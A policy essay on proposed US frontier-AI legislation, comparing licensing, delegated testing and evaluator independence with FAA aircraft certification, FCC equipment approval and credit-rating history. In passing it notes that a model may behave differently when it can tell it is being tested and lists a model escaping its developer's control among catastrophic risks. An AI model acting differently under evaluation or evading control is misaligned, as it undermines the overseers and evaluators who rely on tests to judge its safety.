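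Other members of Congress disagree about whether federal law should override state AI laws. Senate negotiators have a draft that would do so, and they also want a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs outlined on 19 November with Representatives Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would instead set "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Democrats are due to control both chambers from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). That may help the states, but members' positions do not always follow party lines. Maloy is a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, helped write the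 FRONTIER Act's ban on state rules.

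## Granting, conditioning and withdrawing permission

After a law defines which developers it covers, it must specify what they need permission for. An airliner needs several separate approvals before it can carry paying passengers. A Wi-Fi router needs one, and its owner needs no approval to use it. The AI proposals of 2026 range from requiring a licence for each advanced model to requiring developers to publish a report by the day of release.

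### How the FAA approves an aircraft

A manufacturer applies for a type certificate by sending the FAA a form, a three-view drawing of the aircraft and whatever basic data it has. The design generally has to meet the safety rules in force on the day of the application. An application for a large airliner lasts five years. A manufacturer that needs longer has to meet a later version of the rules, so it cannot stay under the old rules by working slowly.

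The agency and the manufacturer then agree on which rules apply to the design and how the manufacturer will prove that the design meets each one. For example, a wing must carry one and a half times the greatest load it is expected to meet in service, for at least three seconds, without breaking. The manufacturer might build a wing and bend it, or calculate the result from tests of a similar wing. Either way, the FAA must agree to the method beforehand, which makes disputes about the result less common.

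The manufacturer flies its prototypes under experimental certificates. When its results look good enough, FAA pilots fly the aircraft too. A jet with a new type of engine must also complete at least 300 hours of flying that resembles ordinary service. If the FAA finds that the design meets every rule on the list, it issues the type certificate, which includes operating limits such as a maximum weight.

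The type certificate covers only the design. To build the aircraft in quantity, the manufacturer needs a production certificate. FAA inspectors examine how the factory checks parts and what it does with faulty ones. Each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate, which stays valid as long as the owner maintains the aircraft properly. The airline needs an operator's certificate. The FAA reviews the airline's manuals, training, maintenance and managers, then observes its flights, sometimes for 100 hours, before the airline may sell tickets.

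The FAA estimates that certifying a new aircraft type takes five to nine years and certifying a changed version of an existing type takes three to five. Boeing applied for the 787's certificate in March 2003 and received it in August 2011, although the company's manufacturing problems caused much of that delay. The FAA usually reviews the factory at the same time as the design. A new airline often needs a year or more to get its certificate.

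Separate certificates let the FAA act against the part of the system that failed. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX over Oregon because workers had not put back four bolts. Because the fault was in manufacturing, the FAA let the existing aircraft fly again after inspections but barred Boeing from building more than 38 a month. It kept that limit until October 2025. When the agency suspects the design, it can suspend the type certificate. It suspended the DC-10's certificate in June 1979, after an engine tore off one of the aircraft in Chicago and 273 people died, and restored it five weeks later.

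### Special conditions for new designs

When a manufacturer wants to use a technology that the rules were not written to cover, the FAA can write special conditions, which are extra rules for that one design. They must provide the same level of safety as the ordinary rules, and the agency normally publishes them for comment first.

In 2007 the FAA set special conditions for the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries because its existing rule dealt with older kinds. Lithium-ion batteries store more energy for their weight but can overheat and burn. The conditions contained nine requirements, including that the design prevent any uncontrolled rise in temperature. Boeing tested the batteries and calculated that one would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. In January 2013, two batteries failed within nine days, when the whole fleet had flown only about 52,000 hours. The National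 Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had wrongly assumed a short circuit in one cell would not spread to the others, and that the FAA had missed the mistake. Airlines could not fly the 787 for about three months while Boeing designed better insulation and a steel case.

Special conditions spared the FAA from choosing between refusing a new technology and approving it under rules that did not fit. The requirements were sensible, but neither the company nor the agency knew enough about how the batteries failed to test for those failures properly. An AI regulator would often have the same gap in its knowledge of the systems it reviews.

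Writing special conditions also takes time. Joby applied in 2018 to certify an electric air taxi that takes off vertically and then flies on wings. The FAA later changed the aircraft's category and didn't publish the final criteria until March 2024, so Joby spent more than five years designing the aircraft without knowing the exact rules for it.

### The FCC's grades of permission

The FCC's most demanding permission is the exclusive licence, which gives one holder a band of frequencies in a given area. Mobile phone companies usually buy these licences at auction, for terms of ten to fifteen years, and must build a network or risk losing the licence. For frequencies sold in 2017, the FCC required networks to cover 40 per cent of the area's population within six years and 75 per cent within twelve. The FCC asks for much less when a transmitter can do little harm to other users of the spectrum.

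Radio and television stations must renew their licences every eight years, and the FCC almost always grants the renewal. Since 1996 the law has required it to do so unless a station has failed to serve the public interest, committed serious violations or shown a pattern of abuse. The agency may not consider whether somebody else would do better. Even before that change, taking a licence away was slow. A rival challenged RKO General's licence for a Boston television station in 1969. The FCC refused to renew it in 1980, and RKO stayed on the air until 1982.

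The FCC can also grant permission on a condition that the applicant has yet to meet. In January 2011 it let LightSquared, a satellite company, go ahead with plans for a national mobile network, provided that the company first solved interference with GPS receivers. Tests then showed that the network would disrupt many of them. In February 2012 the FCC moved to withdraw the permission, and LightSquared filed for bankruptcy three months later. The condition protected GPS users, but investors had spent heavily before anyone ran the decisive tests. A regulator will also come under great pressure to grant permission when refusing may bankrupt a company.

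The FCC's equipment authorisation applies to products rather than to the people who use them. A phone or router maker has a laboratory test a sample, and a private certification body approves it on the FCC's behalf, often within weeks. Makers of devices that emit radio energy only as a by-product, such as monitors, can usually declare compliance themselves. If a later change does not worsen a device's emissions, the maker does not have to file anything. If emissions get worse but stay within the limits, the maker must file new test results before selling the changed version. A more fundamental change needs a new approval.

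The FCC also issues experimental licences, typically for two to five years, to engineers and universities that want to try something the ordinary rules forbid. Holders must not interfere with licensed services and must stop if they do. The lightest rules apply to low-power devices such as Wi-Fi routers and garage door openers, which anyone may use without an individual licence, but users must accept interference from others. In 1985 the FCC opened several bands to new kinds of low-power radio, so the companies that developed Wi-Fi years later did not have to ask for a frequency.

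### What the AI proposals would require

Three bills on frontier AI were before Congress or in public draft in early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The bills differ on whether a developer needs approval in every case.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, comes closest to aircraft certification because it would bar developers from releasing an advanced model until the government had approved it. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. That would be an improvement in at least one respect, because developers could read the law. The administration has not published its own framework, and Conner (2026) notes in *The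 Many Open Questions* that even which models it covers is unclear.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The November outline had emphasised a narrower power, which Congresswoman Sara Jacobs described in her office's announcement as "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

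The draft would also regulate an earlier stage of development than any aviation rule does. Hashim and colleagues report that CAISI could make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or what goes into developing them, and could require a given level of human oversight. The FAA does not tell Boeing how quickly to improve its designs. The rules differ because AI already does much of the work of AI research, whereas an aircraft cannot help design its successor. However, most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, during which developers could release several generations of models.

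The FRONTIER Act would require the least of developers and has no binding federal safety standards. Its November revision dropped the July version's ban on stronger state rules, and Representative Obernolte is no longer formally a sponsor. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer must publish a report on a new model "before, or concurrently with" its release, so the government might first read the report when the public does. A large developer must also file a yearly disclosure statement before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. This requirement falls short of a licence because the statement only lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the text gives the government no grounds for rejecting a complete one. Outside evaluators would report on the largest developers at least every six months, on a schedule that need not match any release.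 Developers that break the reporting rules would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Congresswoman Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

The companies have proposed rules of their own. In the June framework from Anthropic, the government could act against a developer in four situations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
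- The outside evaluator was not qualified or had a stake in the result.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic sets out several optional checks on this power. One would make the agency go to court for any remedy, with temporary orders in urgent cases. Another would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk.

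The last of these would be a serious weakness. If a competent evaluator with full access cleared a model, and government biologists then found that it helps amateurs make a pathogen, none of the four situations would apply and the agency could do nothing. The FAA, by contrast, has the final say on whether a design is safe, even when company employees have done much of the checking. The restriction does address the real danger that officials might invent a safety concern to punish a company they dislike. Published standards and a quick appeal would reduce that danger with fewer drawbacks, and the same framework already proposes equal treatment of comparable models and fast judicial review.

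Anthropic's later draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, seems narrower still. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that the FRONTIER Act counts as catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The company said the bill represents its June proposals, but the June text refers to "significant" risk, not imminent risk. The difference could matter a great deal before a release, because a model that nobody outside the company has used might enable an attack a year later, and a court could reasonably doubt that such an attack was imminent.

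Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. That would be true if courts read the new law as replacing the export controls that the government used in June. If those controls remained available, the government would gain a weak power while keeping a stronger one that is poorly suited to the task.

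*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes Google DeepMind's plan, which the company's head, Demis Hassabis, published on 14 July. Companies would submit models to an industry-funded standards body up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first. Once the process had proved effective, companies would need to go through it to deploy a model in the United States.

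OpenAI has proposed a federal evaluator that could not block a release. Similarly, the National Transportation Safety Board can recommend safety measures but cannot require them. Its reports are very influential, but the FAA rejected its advice on fire protection in cargo holds until after the ValuJet crash. Such an evaluator would be most useful where the public could read its findings and the developer could lose customers.

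| Proposal | What triggers a review | Who examines the model | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | A planned release | Independent verification organisations | Lack of government approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Planned release or internal use | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| FRONTIER Act | The calendar, at least every six months for the largest developers in the July text | Licensed independent organisations | A government order against a dangerous model |
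| Anthropic, June | A regular schedule, plus a published report for a more capable or less protected model | Independent evaluators | An agency or court, after one of four violations |
| Google DeepMind | A planned release, up to thirty days ahead | An industry-funded standards body | Nothing at first, later failure to go through the process |

### An AI model in the aviation chain

Suppose Alder, the invented company with a popular chatbot and $12 billion a year in AI revenue, has to get a new model approved through an aviation-style process. Alder applies and works with the regulator to list the rules the model must meet. No code like the FAA's exists for AI, so they have to write nearly all of them as special conditions. One condition is that the model must not give an untrained person substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen.

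They then have to agree on what counts as proof. Alder could run a trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model. It could also hire experts to attack the model's safeguards. Neither method is as well established as a wing test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that one proposed federal framework depends on methods that do not exist yet, including measures of loss of control and of AI systems improving themselves. A test also stops being informative once most models score well on it. And unlike a wing, a model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested.

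Even if every test attack fails, later attacks may succeed. If each attack has a probability *p* of getting through, the chance that *N* attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)^*N*. This chance is 5 per cent, a threshold statisticians often use, when *p* is roughly 3/*N*. So if Alder's experts make 10,000 attempts and none succeeds, *p* could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, about 300 of a million malicious attempts a year would succeed.

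Aviation has the same statistical problem and has largely solved it. The FAA wants catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to happen only about once in a billion flight hours, and nobody can test for that directly. Engineers instead combine the failure rates of separate parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Alder might try the same calculation with its safeguards, such as a model trained to refuse, a filter on its answers and staff who watch for misuse. But the calculation holds only if the failures are unrelated. Unlike metal fatigue, a determined attacker looks for a prompt that gets past the model and the filter together, and then tells other people about it. Alder's million attempts would also include methods that its experts never thought of.

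Even if the regulator accepts the evidence and issues a type certificate, Alder will want to change the model within weeks and replace it within months. A five-year review that started in December 2021 would be finishing about now, and the model under review would be older than ChatGPT. The Council on Foreign Relations article similarly argues that certifying a system once fails when the system keeps changing.

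The regulator could handle this the way the FCC handles modified radio equipment. Alder could make small changes freely and file new results when a change weakened a safeguard but left the model within its limits. A large gain in dangerous ability would need a new review. Similarly, Anthropic publishes a new report when a model is materially more capable in one of the risk areas than anything the company has deployed before, or has materially weaker safeguards.

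Small changes can add up to a large one. The FAA certified the 737 MAX as a change to a type it had first approved in 1967, and flight-control software that Boeing added to the MAX contributed to both of its crashes. Alder should therefore have to compare each update with the last fully tested version, not with the previous week's version.

The production and airworthiness certificates matter less for AI because copies of a model are identical, which a computer can confirm in moments, whereas aircraft of the same type differ in their bolts and wiring. Withdrawing permission is also easier while the model runs only on Alder's computers, since the company can shut it off worldwide within minutes, faster than any airline can ground a fleet. The FAA could ground the DC-10 because every one needed an airport and nobody could secretly build another. If someone steals the model's weights or Alder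 publishes them, withdrawing the certificate has little effect on the copies.

The operator's certificate transfers better. It covers whether an organisation can run something dangerous safely every day, and much of an AI model's safety depends on that ability. Alder has to notice misuse, guard the weights and repair safeguards after someone breaks them. Because Alder is both manufacturer and operator, the regulator could license the company for these abilities and review individual models more quickly. Hospitals and banks that use Alder's chatbot would not need their own certificates, but a business that can retrain the model or turn off its safeguards probably should have one.

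An AI law could also borrow the experimental licence. Alder might give a few hundred vetted users access to a new model under close monitoring, and widen access as evidence came in. This would produce better evidence about real use than laboratory tests can, while Alder could still withdraw the model. The licence would not suit a model whose weights Alder planned to publish.

### Would licensing protect incumbents and delay useful products?

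Licensing has protected established companies before. In September 1948 the FCC stopped approving new television stations while it worked out how to keep their signals from interfering, which was a real technical problem. It expected the pause to last some months, but the pause lasted until April 1952. The 108 stations that already had permission profited from the delay because they faced no new competitors, and in many cities the only station could choose among the programmes of all the networks.

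Supporters of the AI bills answer that the bills cover only the richest developers. In the statement from the Office of Rep. Trahan, Congressman Franklin, who backs the FRONTIER Act, says it focuses on "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models and leaves start-ups alone. This answers the concern well for a small software firm, but less well for a company growing into a rival of the leaders. If approval cost $50 million a year, Alder would spend about 0.4 per cent of its AI revenue on it. Birch, the invented laboratory with no revenue and a $700 million annual budget, would spend 7 per cent of that budget.

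For now, the cost of computing keeps out far more competitors than a licence would. A frontier developer that can spend a billion dollars on research can probably afford the tests. The greater risk to competition is that a leading company helps to design the tests around its own methods, or that officials take longer to review an unfamiliar applicant. Public standards would help with both problems, as would a government-funded testing service with low fees for new entrants.

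Opponents also say that licensing keeps useful products from people. ITIF's *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) objected that developers who met the other requirements of California's SB 1047 would still face rules that made a model hard to sell. The June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act did not require approval before release, but some in industry objected to its audits and data-sharing rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

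The history of mobile phones supports the general worry that regulators tend to be too slow, because they get blamed for disasters they allow but seldom for benefits they delay. AT&T gave the FCC a detailed plan for a cellular network in 1971, and the first commercial one in the United States opened in Chicago in 1983. Engineers needed some of those years, but arguments at the FCC over who should get the frequencies took up many of them.

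The thirty-day reviews that Google DeepMind proposes would do much less damage. If a developer releases a new leading model every six months, thirty days is a sixth of that time. The review would add less than thirty days for a careful company, which already spends weeks testing before a release and could submit the model during that time. Thirty days might be enough to run existing tests, but it is probably not enough to devise one for an unexpected ability, so the regulator would need a way to extend the review and would have to give its reasons.

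A deadline also needs a rule for what happens when the regulator misses it. If models go on sale automatically, an understaffed agency will let dangerous ones through. If they have to wait, it can hold up the whole industry, as the FCC did with television. A limited release to vetted users would be a reasonable default while a late review continues, at least for models the developer can still switch off.

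## Who does the testing

The FAA issues type certificates, but private designees do most of the checking behind them. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that designees did more than 90 per cent of the FAA's certification work. On a large airliner, most designees work for the manufacturer.

### Why the FAA relies on company employees

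Delegation, the FAA's term for letting outsiders make findings on its behalf, is older than the agency. Private doctors have examined pilots for the government since the 1920s, and in the 1940s aviation officials began appointing engineers at manufacturers to check designs. An airliner needs thousands of findings, many of them routine, such as whether a seat cushion burns too quickly. The manufacturer's engineers also know the design better than anyone outside the company. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

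Under the older arrangement, the FAA appointed individual engineers. Their employer paid them, but they answered to FAA engineers for their findings. In 2005 the agency created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which let a company run its own certification unit. The company chose and managed the unit's members, while the FAA approved the unit's procedures and audited its work. Boeing received its authorisation in 2009.

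The FAA expected the new arrangement to free its engineers for the riskiest parts of each design. The arrangement also put Boeing managers between the FAA and the people making findings on the agency's behalf. Congress wanted more delegation, and in October 2018, 24 days before the first 737 MAX crash, President Trump signed a law requiring the FAA to set goals for making full use of it.

### How MCAS escaped review

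Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat higher and further forward. When the nose was already high, they tended to push it higher, and the control column became too light to satisfy an FAA rule. To fix this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that brought the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

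In the original design, MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It needed both a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and a strong g-force, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In early 2016, test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly at low speed near a stall. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also removed the g-force condition, so a single faulty angle sensor could now trigger MCAS. The system could act again five seconds after the pilot corrected it.

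Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within about four seconds. In a simulator session in 2012, one of the company's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. House investigators found that Boeing did not tell the FAA about this result. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had also left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would trigger. Those alarms would make the problem harder for a crew to recognise.

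Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots of older 737s to train in a simulator for the MAX. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees noted that calling MCAS a new function might mean more certification work and training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a member of Boeing's certification unit agreed. In March 2016, at about the time Boeing expanded MCAS, its chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave the system out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

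The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the expansion, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training told his investigators they had not known. Boeing did not send the engineers a revised safety assessment. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from NASA and the aviation authorities of ten countries and regions, reported in October 2019 that no document given to the FAA had evaluated MCAS as a complete system. The panel believed that fully informed FAA specialists would probably have demanded a special review.

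Meanwhile the FAA delegated more of the project to Boeing's unit, from 28 of 87 certification plans at the start to 79 of 91 by November 2016. The delegated work included the assessment covering MCAS. About 45 people in the FAA's Boeing office oversaw about 1,500 in the unit, or one for every 33. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with an angle sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The pilots' manual did not mention the system. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa and killed 157 people.

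### The 2020 law and the door plug

Congress changed the delegation system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires the FAA to approve each new member of a company's certification unit and assign FAA advisers to the unit's members. It forbids companies from putting undue pressure on those members. It also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the flight controls without the pilot's input. The FAA may not delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will respond.

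The law kept the certification units, and Boeing's remained imperfect. An expert panel created by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had moved the unit's members away from ordinary business managers, which reduced opportunities for retaliation but did not eliminate them. The panel also found a gap between what Boeing's leaders said about safety and what employees experienced.

By then, the 737 MAX had failed in a different way. In January 2024, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane over Oregon. Everyone on board survived. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug in September 2023 so that a supplier's crew could repair some rivets. Nobody made the required record of the removal, so no inspector knew to check the bolts.

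The safety board concluded in June 2025 that Boeing had failed to train, guide and supervise its workers adequately. It also blamed the FAA for not acting effectively on repeated problems with the company's paperwork for removed parts. The transportation inspector general had already reported in October 2024 that the FAA's way of finding and fixing Boeing's production problems was ineffective. Mike Whitaker, who then ran the FAA, told senators that it had been "too hands off" and had relied on audits of documents when it needed more inspections.

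Boeing has since recovered part of its authority. The FAA stopped letting the company issue airworthiness certificates for finished 737 MAXs in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing them in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the other weeks. The FAA had also renewed the ODA under which Boeing's certification unit operates for three years from June 2025.

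### Delegation, weak oversight or missing information

Critics commonly blame the MAX crashes on the FAA's decision to let Boeing certify its own aircraft. Some of the evidence supports this view. In a 2016 Boeing survey of the company unit that did this certification work, 39 per cent of respondents said they saw potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Some members of the unit also knew things about MCAS that the FAA needed to know and did not pass them on. An FAA employee with the same knowledge would have risked less by speaking up.

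Still, delegation cannot be the whole explanation. The FAA used it for decades while flying became far safer, and European regulators also rely on approved company design organisations. A committee of outside experts advising the transportation secretary reported in January 2020 that delegation was sound and should continue. Delegation also does not easily explain the door plug failure. The FAA was issuing the final certificate for every 737 MAX itself when that aircraft left the factory, and its inspectors still did not notice the missing bolts, which were hidden behind the cabin wall.

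Missing information better explains how MCAS passed its review. Engineers could not object to a change they had not heard about, and the ten-second simulator result would have undermined the central assumption in Boeing's assessment if reviewers had known about it. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA, although a jury later acquitted the one who stood trial.

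But the FAA also failed to act on information it already had. Its flight-test staff knew about the larger MCAS, and nobody applied that knowledge to the safety assessment. After the Lion Air crash, the agency knew what the software could do, and its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. House investigators also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled agency specialists in Boeing's favour, including in a dispute about protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine fragments.

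The evidence best supports the view that weak oversight was the main problem on the government's side, and that Boeing's concealment made it much worse. Delegation contributed because it left the knowledge with people whose careers depended on Boeing. A regulator can probably delegate routine findings safely if it keeps the dangerous and unfamiliar ones, learns of every important change, and has enough experts to understand what it is told. The FAA met none of these conditions for MCAS.

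### Private laboratories for radio equipment

The FCC has delegated even more than the FAA, with much less trouble. Since 2015 private certification bodies have issued all its approvals for phones, routers and similar equipment. Accreditation organisations check that the testing laboratories are competent, and the FCC decides which ones to recognise. The manufacturer chooses and pays both the laboratory and the certification body.

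These companies have a reason to please their customers, but the FCC has several safeguards. It writes the limits on radio emissions, and two competent laboratories measuring the same phone should get nearly the same answer. Certification bodies must retest a sample of the products they have approved each year, and they must consult the FCC before approving a product whose technology has no settled test. The FCC also has its own laboratory. After the *Chicago Tribune* reported in 2019 that several popular phones exceeded the limit for radio energy absorbed by the body, FCC engineers tested the models and found that they complied.

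A laboratory with excellent instruments can still be a poor choice to inspect equipment for hidden security flaws if its owner might want those flaws there. The FCC addressed this risk in May 2025 with rules that bar laboratories, certification bodies and accreditation organisations owned or controlled by certain foreign governments or companies on US security lists. It estimated that laboratories in China tested about three quarters of the electronics used in the United States, and some of those laboratories belonged to the Chinese state. That September the FCC moved to withdraw recognition from seven laboratories.

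An AI regulator could readily copy the ownership rules, since an evaluator may see a model's weights or learn how to defeat its safeguards. It could not yet copy the whole system, because a radio laboratory compares a measurement with a published number, while an AI evaluator often has to invent the test and then decide what the result means. An AI evaluator who wants to please the customer can therefore do so much more easily.

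### When the company under review pays

Credit-rating agencies show what can happen when private evaluators have that much discretion. They grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors paid for the ratings until about 1970, when the agencies began charging the companies and banks that sell the bonds. Regulators made the ratings more valuable by writing them into rules on what banks and pension funds could hold. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, this is the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators.

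The change in who paid appears to have affected the ratings. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared Moody's, which started charging issuers in 1970, with Standard & Poor's, which started in 1974. In the years between, Moody's rated the same bonds higher on average than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

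The effect was modest for ordinary corporate bonds, whose ratings remained useful, but the ratings of mortgage securities were disastrous. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crash, found that Moody's had given its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of them. Thousands of companies issue ordinary bonds, so an agency could risk annoying one. But a few large banks put together most of the mortgage securities, which were new and complicated enough for an agency to justify a generous assumption. Payment by issuers was only part of the cause, along with bad models and a national fall in house prices.

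AI evaluation looks more like the mortgage market. The FRONTIER Act's strictest duties would cover roughly five companies, so an evaluator that lost one as a client would lose much of its potential income. The product is also new, and experts disagree about how to judge it.

Banks could also ask several agencies for an early opinion and then hire the most generous one. This kind of shopping does damage even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose that Alder, the invented chatbot company, has a model with a dangerous ability that any competent evaluator has a 20 per cent chance of missing. If the government picks one evaluator at random, the danger goes unnoticed 20 per cent of the time. If Alder can consult five evaluators whose mistakes are independent and hire one that found nothing, the chance that at least one misses the danger is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. Evaluators who all use the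 same tests would tend to miss the same things, which would reduce both Alder's gain from shopping and the public's benefit from a second opinion.

A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked makes their reports more accurate. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator on the two-year trial, published in 2013. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59 per cent. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the regulator instead assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy. These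 auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

The trial changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment would achieve on its own. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging whether a model could escape its developer's control. The repeated measurements probably mattered a great deal, and an AI regulator would need the staff to do the equivalent.

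The United States nearly tried random assignment for credit ratings. In 2010 the Senate voted for an amendment by Al Franken under which a board would have chosen the agency for each new mortgage security. Negotiators replaced it with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the system. Such a rule would have a better chance if an AI law included it from the start, before a large evaluation industry exists to lobby against it.

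### Licensed private evaluators

Private AI evaluation already exists on a small scale. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece supporting the FRONTIER Act's approach, credits much of the best independent work to METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These small organisations depend on whatever access they can negotiate with developers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, companies now grant access at their own discretion, under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. Evaluators therefore have reason to worry that a company will refuse them access after a harsh report.

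Hashim and colleagues note that the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would both rely on independent verification organisations. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, requires an organisation applying for a licence to show that it is independent of the AI industry and to submit a plan with its tests, methods and staff qualifications. A very large developer must give its evaluator unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The evaluator sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to get the conclusions softened. The report must also describe any important limit on what the evaluator could see.

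An evaluator would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had found the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give evaluators a strong reason to test thoroughly. But a weak evaluator could collect fees for years before anything went wrong, and if there were only two or three evaluators, the government might hesitate to revoke a licence. Under the bill, an evaluator would also lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, which could happen quickly. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

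The bill leaves the choice of evaluator to the developer. For the separate yearly audit of large developers, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. Anthropic's draft bill has a similar rule on fees, according to Bot Mutiny. These rules would prevent a developer from openly paying for a good report, but it could still hire a more lenient firm the next year, and that possibility is enough to influence an evaluator with five possible customers.

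Anthropic dealt with this problem better in its June framework, which warns against "evaluator shopping". The government could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigor of their public reasoning, and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. A common industry fund could pay them. Evaluators would disclose their funding and any shares they owned, and might have to wait before taking a job with a developer. They could also publish their disagreements with the developer's risk report, without revealing secrets.

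These measures match what worked in Gujarat, except that Anthropic does not propose repeating a sample of the evaluations. It firmly recommends a duty to hire an evaluator, but presents the ratings, random assignment and pooled funding only as options for governments. Congress should make random assignment compulsory, at least for the largest developers. There are so few of them that the regulator could reasonably assign two evaluators to each and compare their findings.

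The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes separating the funding further. AI companies could pay for shared testing tools but could not fund the body that defines "safe" and "tested." Industry money is less dangerous when it pays for tools that everyone can inspect. Similarly, the FCC sets emission limits, while private laboratories paid by manufacturers do the measuring.

Companies also worry about what evaluators will learn. NetChoice, a technology trade group, warned that the audits in the June draft could endanger trade secrets, the Washington Examiner reported. The July text lets a developer impose security rules on its yearly auditor, including limits on taking notes and copying documents. Some limits are sensible because an evaluator's stolen files could help an attacker. But an auditor who cannot keep notes will struggle to defend a critical finding six months later, so it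 would be better to let evaluators keep their records in a secure room at the company or the regulator.

### Government evaluators inside the companies

The SAFE AI Act avoids the question of who pays the evaluator by giving the job to government employees inside the companies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) likewise proposes examiners inside AI companies, based on the supervision of large banks and nuclear plants. It notes that the Pentagon stations contract inspectors in weapons factories to watch the work as it happens. Schiff (2026), the MONITOR Act's sponsor, called independent monitors within the companies one of the most promising suggestions in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, though his bill uses private organisations.

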